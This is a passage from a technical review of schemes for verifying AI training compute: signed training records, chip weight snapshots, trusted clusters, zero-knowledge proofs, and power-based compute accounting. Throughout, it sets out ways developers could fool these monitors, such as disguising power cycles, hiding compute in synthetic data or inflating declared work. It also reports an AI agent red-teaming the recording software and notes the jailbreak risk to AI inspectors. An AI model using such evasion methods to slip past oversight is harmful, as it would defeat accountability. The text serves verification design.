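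Precomputed results in the data would pass verification, as they would in segment retraining. The size limit prevents a developer from storing the weights in the code, but someone still has to inspect the code and data. The record contains only hashes, so the developer must also keep the text for inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest reducing this storage by having the verifier pick hashes at random and the developer keep only the matching data.

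A valid record doesn't prove that the declared work took place when the developer claims. An update is true if it leads to the right weights, even if the developer calculated those weights in an earlier run and has now loaded them from storage. The search hashes can help catch this kind of double counting, since an inspector could ask the developer to explain two records with the same text in the same order. A replay also wouldn't expose useless operations in the declared code, because it would repeat them. But the exported program lists its operations, so the recording software could count them and an inspector could look for any that serve no purpose.

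Like segment retraining, Training Witnesses cannot detect upstream computation. In reinforcement learning, it can record each batch as it arrives, but it certifies only the updates, not the generation of the attempts.

### The attestation program

All of these checks depend on a small attestation program that runs on the developer's own computer. It holds the signing keys, checks the rest of the recording software and supplies the secrets behind the random choices. The verifier relies on the program's signed report that the replays took place and matched, and never repeats an update itself. A developer who could make the program sign anything could invent a whole record.

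Liu and Sharma describe two ways to protect the program. In their proofs, they assume that the program produces a zero-knowledge proof of its own calculations. For speed, the working version instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside deliberately confusing code. They call the security of this version an engineering assumption. The overheads of 1.19 and 1.11 times apply only to the working version. The zero-knowledge version has a stronger guarantee but would presumably be slower.

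According to *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), white-box cryptography has to withstand an attacker who can read the code, run it at will, watch its memory and change values as it runs. The program has to keep the attacker from extracting the key or copying the code for use elsewhere, since someone who can run the code may not need the key. Researchers had formally defined security for programs in which both sides share a secret key, but not for programs that use public keys, as the signatures in Witnesses do. *Faulting original McEliece's implementations is possible* (2023) reports that attacks which deliberately cause errors in a calculation can often bypass the code's obfuscation, and can reduce days or weeks of work to less than a day.

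The developer's code also shares a running Python process with parts of the recording software. The software checks that nobody has altered its functions and blocks risky operations, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort. They had an AI agent, Kimi K3, test the software in place of a professional security audit. The agent spent eight hours trying to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data, and failed. This is some evidence that the software can resist casual cheating by researchers, but a government could assign a team of specialists to the task for months.

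A verifier could depend less on the program by repeating a few updates on its own machines, since the record already fixes what the weights should be before and after each update. The developer would have to save the full state for those updates and have no say in which ones are repeated. The verifier would need somewhere to run the code without taking the weights and data away.

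## Checking a secret record: trusted clusters and zero-knowledge proofs

To repeat even one update, a verifier needs the weights, data and code, which developers will not hand over. Researchers have proposed either running the check on an isolated cluster that both sides agree on and that reports only the result, or having the developer supply a cryptographic proof that the training followed the declared steps.

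### Weight snapshots on the chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal begins with the chips, because a verifier can't ask for the record of a run it doesn't know about. About once every ten days, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. The snapshots happen at random moments so that developers can't swap in false weights just beforehand. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the weights, called a shard. The firmware hashes the copy and either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

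Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for physical tampering. For every hash, the developer must file a hashed training record that leads to the weights in the snapshot. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated record would almost never lead to those weights. The snapshot therefore ties a record to a particular chip and time, which retraining segments alone can't do.

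### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates how many chips the verifier must sample in each inspection period:

- q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))
- inspections per period ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q) × Tₘ ÷ T

Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips the developer owns. Each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, the verifier inspects every Tₘ days, and p is the desired chance of detection. The first part of q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip was used in the run, and the second is the chance that it saved at least one snapshot during the period.

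An H100 can do about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep 317 of them busy for a year. If the developer owns 100,000, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.32% chance of being one of the 317. With a snapshot every ten days and inspections every 30 days, about 95% of those 317 chips would have saved at least one snapshot by the time of an inspection, so the chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is about 0.30%. Detecting the run with 90% probability then requires inspecting 763 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days. Shavit gives 771 for a slightly smaller run.

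The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| None | 763 |
| 99% chance of detection | 1,526 |
| Chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed | 305 |
| One snapshot every 100 days | 2,800 |
| Half the computation, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,527 |
| Ten million chips | about 76,000 |

Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed, which is the hardest case for the verifier because the developer then needs the fewest chips. But a snapshot taken before the run passes a legal limit doesn't show a violation. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, the 763 inspections give a 90% chance of catching a run that reaches twice that amount. To catch a run by the time it reaches 10²⁵, the verifier has to halve the computation figure in the formula, which doubles the number of inspections.

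A developer would gain little by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit found that even stretching a run to 100 times its original length lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the verifier would have more rounds to find one of the chips. Spreading the work over more chips makes detection more likely.

Companies could also pool their chips so that each contributed only a few. Shavit therefore proposes that an international verifier treat all the world's chips as one stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Finding a run the size of GPT-3's at a single developer with 100,000 chips would take 24,300 inspections a year.

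### Opening the record on a trusted cluster

After the developer files its hashes, the verifier chooses which segments and data to check. The verifier enters the chosen hashes into the trusted cluster, and the developer enters the matching files. The cluster hashes the files to confirm that they match, retrains the segment and compares the relevant part of the result with the snapshot. It then reports only "passed" or "failed". If the record passes, the cluster can also calculate the run's total computation or test the model's abilities.

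The verifier has to trust the cluster's calculations, and the developer has to trust that nothing can leak out of it. Shavit proposes cutting the cluster off from outside networks and giving it no permanent storage. A third party could run it, or the two sides could supervise it together. He suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip, to avoid compatibility problems.

Repeating 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would take 1,000 H100s a little over a day at full theoretical speed. A state could afford that for a few runs, but the cost grows with the amount of training it has to check. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead.

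The scheme also depends on several things that don't yet exist. The verifier needs a complete register of chips and their owners, which would require governments to track chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors must be able to recognise tampering, and the firmware must identify which part of a chip's memory holds weights. Shavit concedes that no simple way exists to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. When he wrote, developers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. Most importantly, the verifier needs a reliable way to recognise a spoofed record, but the proof-of-training-data tests are still heuristics.

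### Confidential computing

Some chips can already keep a calculation secret from the machine's owner. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and signs a statement identifying the program. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre chips since the H100. A developer could load its record into such an environment, and the verifier could check the signed statement to confirm that the agreed test had run.

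Auditing training with trusted hardware can be fast enough for real use. In the fine-tuning audit from *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the provider commits to intermediate results during training, and trusted hardware later repeats a random sample of the calculations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that training took 11 to 36% longer with this audit, and that for a 14-billion-parameter model the provider had to store 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. Storage could therefore become a problem before computing time does.

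The weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Shavit adds that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security, and the developer has that access. He relies on physical inspection to discover such attacks afterwards. A regulator overseeing domestic companies might accept this, but a rival state has more reason to worry that the manufacturer's government has interfered with the chips.

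*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore describes a system that tries to avoid any chip that both sides must trust. Simple devices on the network cables hash the traffic between the developer's machines and send the verifier only signed hashes. The developer keeps the traffic and later brings randomly chosen parts into an isolated test environment, where processors from different sources repeat the same calculations and compare their answers. The developer also receives a copy of everything the network devices send out, so it can recompute the hashes and detect any attempt to smuggle out secrets.

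This system needs no new features on the AI chips, which removes one of the main obstacles to Shavit's proposal. Cankaya aims to keep the system's cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but the design is a draft. It relies on guards, cameras and inspections, and the two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, which might only reflect a hardware fault. Harack and colleagues think special verification hardware and a jointly verified data centre could together be ready within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

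### What a proof of training proves

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a shared cluster. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which introduced the Kaizen system, defines such a proof as showing that a developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about either.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning. The developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and a description of the training method. For every update, it proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the gradients follow from the declared loss, and that the update rule changed the weights correctly. The batches, gradients and other intermediate values stay secret. Each proof contains hashes of the model before and after the update,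 so the developer can chain the proofs together and compress them into a single proof of 4 to 6 MB. The paper reports that a verifier can check this proof in under 200 milliseconds.

Unlike the signed record in Training Witnesses, the chain doesn't depend on keys staying hidden in a program on the developer's computer. If the proof system is sound, a developer who skipped an update or changed the learning rate would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

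To build a zero-knowledge proof, the developer turns the training into a very large set of equations and commits to every value in them. The verifier, or a hash standing in for it, then supplies random challenges that false values would almost certainly fail. Most of the training computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. With a method called sumcheck, the developer can prove a sum of 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, in 30 short rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs.

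### Why proving is slow

AI chips are fast partly because they use short, imprecise numbers, often 16 bits long. Xia and colleagues explain that many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers of about 256 bits, and a single multiplication at that size takes many ordinary operations. The developer must also commit to all the intermediate values, which take up far more space than the model. Proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 TB of memory in total. The proving work fitted on an 80 GB chip only because the software processed one layer at a time.

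Researchers have proved training steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but at that size only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Xia and colleagues, one of whom helped develop the VeriLoRA system, timed it again on an 80 GB A100 chip. One step of the 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to verify. For a seven-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself, whereas VeriLoRA's developers had first reported a factor of about 1,000. At 327 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps would take one chip 38 days, although several chips could prove different steps at the same time.

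| System | What the developer proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training iteration | VGG-11, an image model | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion parameters | 327 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

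The times come from different hardware and settings, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Akgül and colleagues' figures look much better than VeriLoRA's, but according to Xia and colleagues, Akgül's team did not report the size of its model. Pre-training would also be harder to prove than any of these LoRA runs because it changes every weight.

The last system in the table, Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proves how well a finished model performs rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run. The proof could confirm a claim about the model's ability or give a verifier a reliable loss to compare with scaling laws, but it doesn't establish which data or how much computation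 produced the model.

ZKPROV, a 2025 system by Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, also leaves the individual training steps out of its proof. It cryptographically links a model to a dataset that an authority has approved, so users can check where the model came from without seeing the data. This is useful to a hospital that wants a model trained on approved records, but a proof without the training steps can't show how much training took place.

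### A proposal for frontier runs

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) attribute to Baker and colleagues an estimate that proving training would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, proofs for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a different design, which nobody has built, could keep the overhead on training to single-digit percentages, and that a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months.

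Most of the saving comes from proving only a random sample. Before the run, the developer commits to the data, starting weights and a secret description of the model. During the run, its software hashes selected intermediate results in every layer, while a device on the network hashes the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step and some of its results. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that those results follow from the committed inputs. If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries will almost certainly include one:

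- chance of missing them all = (1 − 0.01)⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Earlier systems prove a simplified, whole-number version of the calculation. In this design, the developer would instead prove the rounded arithmetic that the chip performed, by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checking that the rounding rules were followed. Each step also adds its declared FLOP to a running total, and the proof fails if the total exceeds a limit fixed at the start. This would work well for enforcing a legal threshold, as long as all the relevant computation is part of the declared run.

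For Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2 to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of it comes from making the chips give the same result every time, which slowed a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%. Each copy of the weights takes up about 810 GB, so the developer would store only the copies from the last 100 steps, which total 81 TB, and recreate earlier ones from checkpoints.

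The low estimate applies only to one way of dividing a model among chips. With another common method, which splits individual layers, current settings for repeatable results cut communication speed between chips by 64 to 89%. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of today's strongest models involve at least one of these.

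Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. They presumably mean proving it in the chip's own arithmetic, since they also describe earlier systems that proved training for larger models in simplified arithmetic. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The 36 months are best read as a research target that depends on several groups making progress at once.

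### If the cryptography fails

All these schemes depend on hashes, so a weakness in a hash function could undermine them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use SHA-256, a widely used standard, for network traffic. They use Poseidon, which takes less computation inside proofs, for most other data. They say other hashes suited to proofs could replace it.

The damage from a weakness in the hash function would depend on what attack it allowed. If a developer could create two files with the same hash, it could commit to one and later reveal the other, but it would need to prepare both before committing. To replace a file it had already committed to, it would need a stronger attack that finds a different file matching an existing hash. Older commitments might therefore remain secure even if a weakness made new ones unsafe. A verifier could also require commitments under two unrelated hash functions,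 so that a forger would have to defeat both with the same pair of files.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also fail in other ways. VeriLoRA relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Xia and colleagues describe hash-based proof systems as plausibly safe from such computers. A flaw in the proof system could let a developer prove a false claim without leaving any visible sign. On a trusted cluster, the verifier would repeat the training, which gives it a separate chance to catch the false claim.

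### Valid proofs about data with hidden origins

Even a perfect proof of training would not detect the computation of an undeclared teacher model, and neither would a trusted cluster. Segment retraining fails for the same reason, because the student did train on the committed text. The running total will be correct for the student but leave out the teacher.

The developer could add a proof that a declared teacher generated the text, but the teacher's size might overstate the computation it needed. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which someone keeps a model's full number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce its calculations to those of a much smaller model. The proof is valid even though the larger calculation never took place. A developer could use this to claim chip time for work it didn't need to do, so the verifier has to examine the model as well as the proof.

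Proofs deal better with stored results that declared code copies into the weights. Akgül and colleagues' system restricts training code in much the same way as Baker and colleagues proposed, and leaves the same gap in the loss and forward pass. If the developer keeps the model's design secret, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues intend, the verifier can't inspect the loss and forward pass without another private check.

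### Inspecting the data in private

A trusted cluster can run any inspection that the two sides agree on, including the earlier tests for stored results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that AI systems that can work on secret material and release only a harmless result could be available in one to four years. These systems would need to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions. The risk is greater here because the developer supplies the text that the inspecting model reads.

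The developer could also prove the result of an inspection. In a system called ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it first proves that its committed model came from its committed data, and auditors can later ask for the results of further calculations on them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers prove what share of a random sample of documents a public classifier flags. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the sample is likely to mislead:

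- margin of error = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of documents sampled, and δ is the accepted chance that the true share exceeds the sample share by more than the margin. With a 1% chance of error, the margin is 4.8 percentage points for 1,000 documents and 1.5 points for 10,000. This is precise enough for a rule about the general composition of a dataset but not for finding a few forbidden documents.

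A proof would take much longer if a large model had to read the documents. Xia and colleagues found that proving a language model's calculations took about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across several systems. At those rates, a proof covering 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would take about six hours to ten days. A trusted cluster could read the same sample much faster because it wouldn't have to produce a proof.

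Some checks need information from outside the developer's files, such as a person's judgement or a web page. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can handle every such check in a standard model of cryptography, however long the two sides compute. Such a method becomes possible if the outside source signs each answer. A developer who wants to prove privately that a text came from a web archive might need the archive to sign its records. Alternatively, the two sides could run the check on an isolated cluster that holds a copy of the archive.

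### What leaks

Even a check that reports only "passed" or "failed" reveals some information. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, far too little to copy a model, but a single answer could reveal whether a company trained on a particular document. The two sides would need to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number. Shavit's scheme may also reveal how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which helps the verifier choose segments to retrain.

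Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and weights, but often not the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method is usually part of the public proof or of the program that checks it, although companies often treat it as a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the model's design private, but an observer could still infer the model's number of layers and approximate size. The time a proof takes could also reveal information about a batch, so Akgül and colleagues extended some proofs to a fixed duration.

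## Accounting for every chip-hour in a data centre

A verifier who has checked a training record knows how much computation the run took, but the developer's chips may have done other work. In compute accounting, the verifier looks for that work in the capacity that the declared records don't explain. This method covers only the data centres the verifier knows about.

Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to measure a chip's rate of computation from outside. They describe three alternatives. The verifier can assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently, estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check that the chips' physical behaviour matches the declared work.

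### Chip-hours and utilisation

If the verifier assumes efficient execution, it only has to count the hours for which the chips were active. It then calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

- chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (chip's theoretical operations per hour × utilisation)

Model operations are the calculations that training or text generation requires, each counted once. Utilisation is the share of the chip's theoretical speed that the work achieves.

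Electricity meters on each server could show when the chips were active. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident seals and cameras to protect the meters, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The chip's maker normally supplies the figure for its theoretical speed, but the maker might be helping the developer to cheat. To check the chip, the verifier can compare it with a known one, or take it apart and scan it.

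Utilisation is harder to establish because it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Large training runs commonly reach about 50%. The verifier can look at what similar runs have achieved on similar chips, or model the work in detail, but Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain.

Some chips may also run climate models or other scientific software. The developer could move this work to ordinary processors, or the verifier could rerun parts of a simulation from one saved state to another, much as it retrains a segment.

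### A month on 10,000 chips

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and all of them are active for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, each chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run accounts for about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total.

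The table shows how much the developer could have hidden behind the same declaration.

| What really happened | Chip-hours left over | Further training possible in that time, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The run took place at 40% utilisation | 0.26 million | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| The run took place at 50% utilisation | 1.6 million | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| A tenth of the declared operations never ran | 0.95 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
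| Half of the declared work was a copy of the other half | 3.7 million | 5.4 × 10²⁴ |
| None of the declared work took place | 7.2 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

Even in the honest case, the 4% left over after accounting for the run would be enough to train a model like GPT-3 every month. The two sides therefore need to agree on how large a remainder is acceptable, and for how long.

The last row is the reason for checking the training data. If the declared code only copied precomputed results, the chip-hours would still seem almost fully explained, and even a perfect estimate of utilisation would not reveal the copying.

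The second row shows why the verifier should assume a high utilisation. If it had assumed 50%, the declared run would have accounted for only 77% of the chip-hours, and a developer who had secretly used the rest would have had to explain them. But an honest developer who reached only 40% would also have to explain some of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping less efficient developers reach it, possibly with compensation. Between rival states, that help would amount to transferring technology.

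Text generation makes the estimate harder. Suppose a developer declares that a model with 10¹² parameters wrote 10¹² tokens of synthetic data, which requires 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10% utilisation, this work would take 5.6 million chip-hours, but at 20% it would take only 2.8 million. A developer who claimed 10% but achieved 20% could use the spare 2.8 million chip-hours to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the computation of the declared work. Low utilisation isn't necessarily suspicious, because some services give up throughput to answer each user faster.

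### Inflated claims

The formula credits developers with every model operation they declare, so they can also gain chip-hours by inflating their declarations. Baker and colleagues propose separate checks for duplicated work, padded code and predictable outputs.

A search for duplicated work has to include approximate copies, because a developer can disguise a copy by making small changes. Honest developers sometimes repeat work too, so the verifier would allow some repetition but require it to be rare, since a developer can usually store a result and reuse it.

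Baker and colleagues consider padded code the hardest of the three to detect. A compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip, can often recognise operations whose results the program never uses. An AI model could also read the code to look for padding. If the padding consists of extra parameters or data, the verifier can compare the trained model's performance with what scaling laws predict.

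Outputs are predictable if, for example, a developer designs a large model that nearly always gives the same answers as a small one. Rerunning the large model would then reproduce the small model's text and seem to confirm that the large model had produced it, so the verifier also has to check the intermediate results. These would normally differ between the two models, unless the developer had designed the large model to make them predictable too. Restrictions on the structure of the code would make that harder.

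### Estimating operations from power

Instead of guessing the utilisation, a verifier can try to measure the number of operations. Every operation uses some energy, so a chip's power draw gives some indication of how much it has computed. But power draw reflects every operation the chip performs, including repeats. All of these count as hardware operations, and in training there are often more of them than model operations.

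The difference comes mainly from the backward pass, which needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes up a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. If the chip repeats the whole forward pass, it performs about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The account then becomes:

- hardware operations explained = declared model operations × hardware operations per model operation

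In the example, a developer who repeated the whole forward pass would perform 1.33 × 10²⁵ hardware operations for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier allowed for this but the developer had stored all the results instead, the developer could use 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for hidden work. The strictest rule would allow no repetition, but Baker and colleagues say this would make training much less efficient. Text generation doesn't have this problem, because it normally involves no repeated operations.

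The number of operations per joule also varies a great deal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports measurements on an Nvidia A100 chip performing the same kind of matrix multiplication in different ways. An operation took 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) when the chip multiplied 8-bit zeros, and up to 19.5 when it multiplied 32-bit numbers. Even among 16-bit operations, the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the particular numbers involved. A developer can therefore do its declared work cheaply, let the verifier believe it was expensive, and spend the energy it saved on hidden work:

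- hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of cost per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

The overhead is the energy that the chip uses for anything other than calculation. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

With these measurements, a verifier who knew only the power use and the declared numerical precision couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed one because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. This worst case may not be achievable, but in a practical test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity in a run that used the same energy as an honest one.

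Additional information reduces the limit, and each row of the next table includes the conditions above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest possible hidden work, as a multiple of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Power use and the precision of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from a rerun at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a real language model's layer | 0.071 |
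| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work gives the largest absolute improvement, but the verifier needs the training record to do it. The energy a chip uses per operation also depends on its voltage, which changes with its clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the limit falls only to about one. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, nobody yet has a deployable way to determine the clock speed. An antenna beside the rack might detect it.

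The example data centre has a theoretical capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the month. If the same multiples applied there, a multiple of 0.34 would leave room for about 9 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, nearly as many as in the declared run, and 0.059 would leave room for about 1.5 × 10²⁴. The researchers measured individual chips and haven't extended the formula to a whole data centre. In a data centre, a developer could also choose how to spread its declared work among the chips.

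A related loophole arises if the verifier can only narrow a chip's activity down to a few possibilities. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first could have done either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and the second either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could claim that the first did 100 of A and the second did 100 of B, when the first actually did 200 of B and the second did 200 of A. This would complete the claimed workloads and leave 200 operations for secret use. The verifier can prevent this by crediting only assignments in which each server does the work that suits it best.

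### Recognising training from its power pattern

The remaining option is to check how power use varies over time. The verifier reruns the declared work on similar chips, or models it, to find the expected pattern, then accepts only the chip-hours that show it. This also helps with the first option, since a developer who found a way to train more efficiently than expected might produce an unfamiliar pattern. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might instead compress the work into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern.

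Training on many chips has a particularly recognisable pattern of power use. The chips draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a whole facility could detect this cycle when the developer had declared only inference, which means running finished models. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power use. They used a published model of data centre power for the training part and designed the inference part themselves.

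Slow chips and changing temperatures make the length of the cycle drift, which defeats tests that look for a single fixed frequency. One such test detected 98% of simulated training runs with a steady cycle, but only 23% when the drift was moderate. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and finds the best path through them:

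- score = average over frames of (how far the chosen frequency stands out − penalty for changing frequency since the last frame)

The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1% of inference runs. A fairly simple meter would be enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the cycle. Random pauses between updates hid at most 24% of the five-minute windows, and training took 159% longer. Varying the amount of work in each update hid more. An extreme version hid 55% of the windows without slowing the chips, but in a small experiment, a 30-million-parameter model needed 267% more tokens to reach the same loss. A second version hid 73% of the windows and needed 93% more tokens, or 81% more after the researchers retuned the training settings.

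Hiding is harder over longer periods. At a threshold of one false alarm per thousand runs, the verifier caught every run that used the first version within six hours of monitoring. Within a day, it caught 87% of runs that used the second version, and some of the rest would probably have escaped however long it watched. Nobody has shown that a large model's learning would suffer as much. A developer could also smooth the power use with batteries, although a second meter between the batteries and the chips would reveal the cycle again.

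The method detects a repeating cycle, which workloads other than training can also produce. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five types of load that only resembled training, such as regular bursts of user requests. Several kinds of classifier labelled at least 97% of these simulated loads as training. A declared training run should also produce a cycle, and the method can't tell how large the run is, so it is most useful for data centres that declare no training at all. An undeclared teacher model that writes synthetic data is doing inference, so its power use would look much like that of an ordinary AI service.

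### Receipts attached to intermediate results

Attaching a count to the results would avoid most of this estimation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor" that can monitor the data and instructions going in and out. The design would be open so that rival states could inspect it.

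Whenever the chip produces an intermediate result, such as a gradient or a piece of the model's weights, the guarantee processor signs a receipt for the number of operations used to produce it. The receipt and the result go to the next chip together. If three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to a result, its receipt gives X + Y + Z. At the end of training, the receipts can be traced back to the random starting weights and give a total for the whole model. The developer can then prove that the total is below a limit without revealing the exact figure.

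The processors have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose three chips each do two units of work on an update. The combined result represents six units of work, and all three chips receive a copy. Adding up the chips' totals at the next update would count those six units three times. Petrie and colleagues say the receipts therefore need to track in some detail where the operations came from.

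The developer could also use these receipts for compute accounting, by showing that the operations on all of them add up to the data centre's capacity. The guarantee processors could confirm that some chips were idle. The accounting would then use a signed count of operations instead of an assumed utilisation.

Receipts might also account for the computation used to produce synthetic data. If a teacher model ran on FlexHEG chips, its text could come with a receipt for the operations that produced it, and the student's chips could add those operations to the student's total. Receipts can also contain hashes of the training data, so a verifier could compare the student's training text with the text that other monitored chips had produced.

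But a developer could copy the text to an ordinary computer, discard the receipt, reformat the text and load it as human writing. Human writing has no receipt either, so the verifier could conclude nothing from its absence. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might smuggle in computation disguised as training data, an open problem they think is probably solvable. They mention limiting training to known, audited datasets as a simple way to exclude certain kinds of data. This would help here too, but it would also exclude a lot of legitimate new material. For text outside those datasets, the verifier would still have to trace where it came from.

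The receipts would also need separate entries for training a teacher model and for generating text with it, because only the text generation can count toward the student model's compute total under EU rules.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wanted systems of this kind to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that new AI chips with such a system built in would replace older chips in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Replacing the component that connects existing chips to the network would be faster. Changing only the built-in software would be faster still, but an attacker with physical access might disable its security check by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical circumstances and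 5% if regulations required it.

### Network taps and sampled recomputation

Cankaya's proposed system monitors a data centre's network cables instead of its chips. It hashes the traffic and reruns random samples of the work that produced it. The system divides the data centre into groups of machines that can communicate outside their group only through monitored links. On each link, a piece of glass splits the light in the optical fibre and sends a copy to a hashing device called a network tap. The developer keeps a list of what each part of the traffic was.

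In the isolated test environment, a fast AI chip repeats the declared work. A simpler, more trustworthy device controls the chip and withholds the developer's claimed answer from it, so a compromised chip can't just return that answer. At least three independently built sets of computers must agree on a result before the environment releases it.

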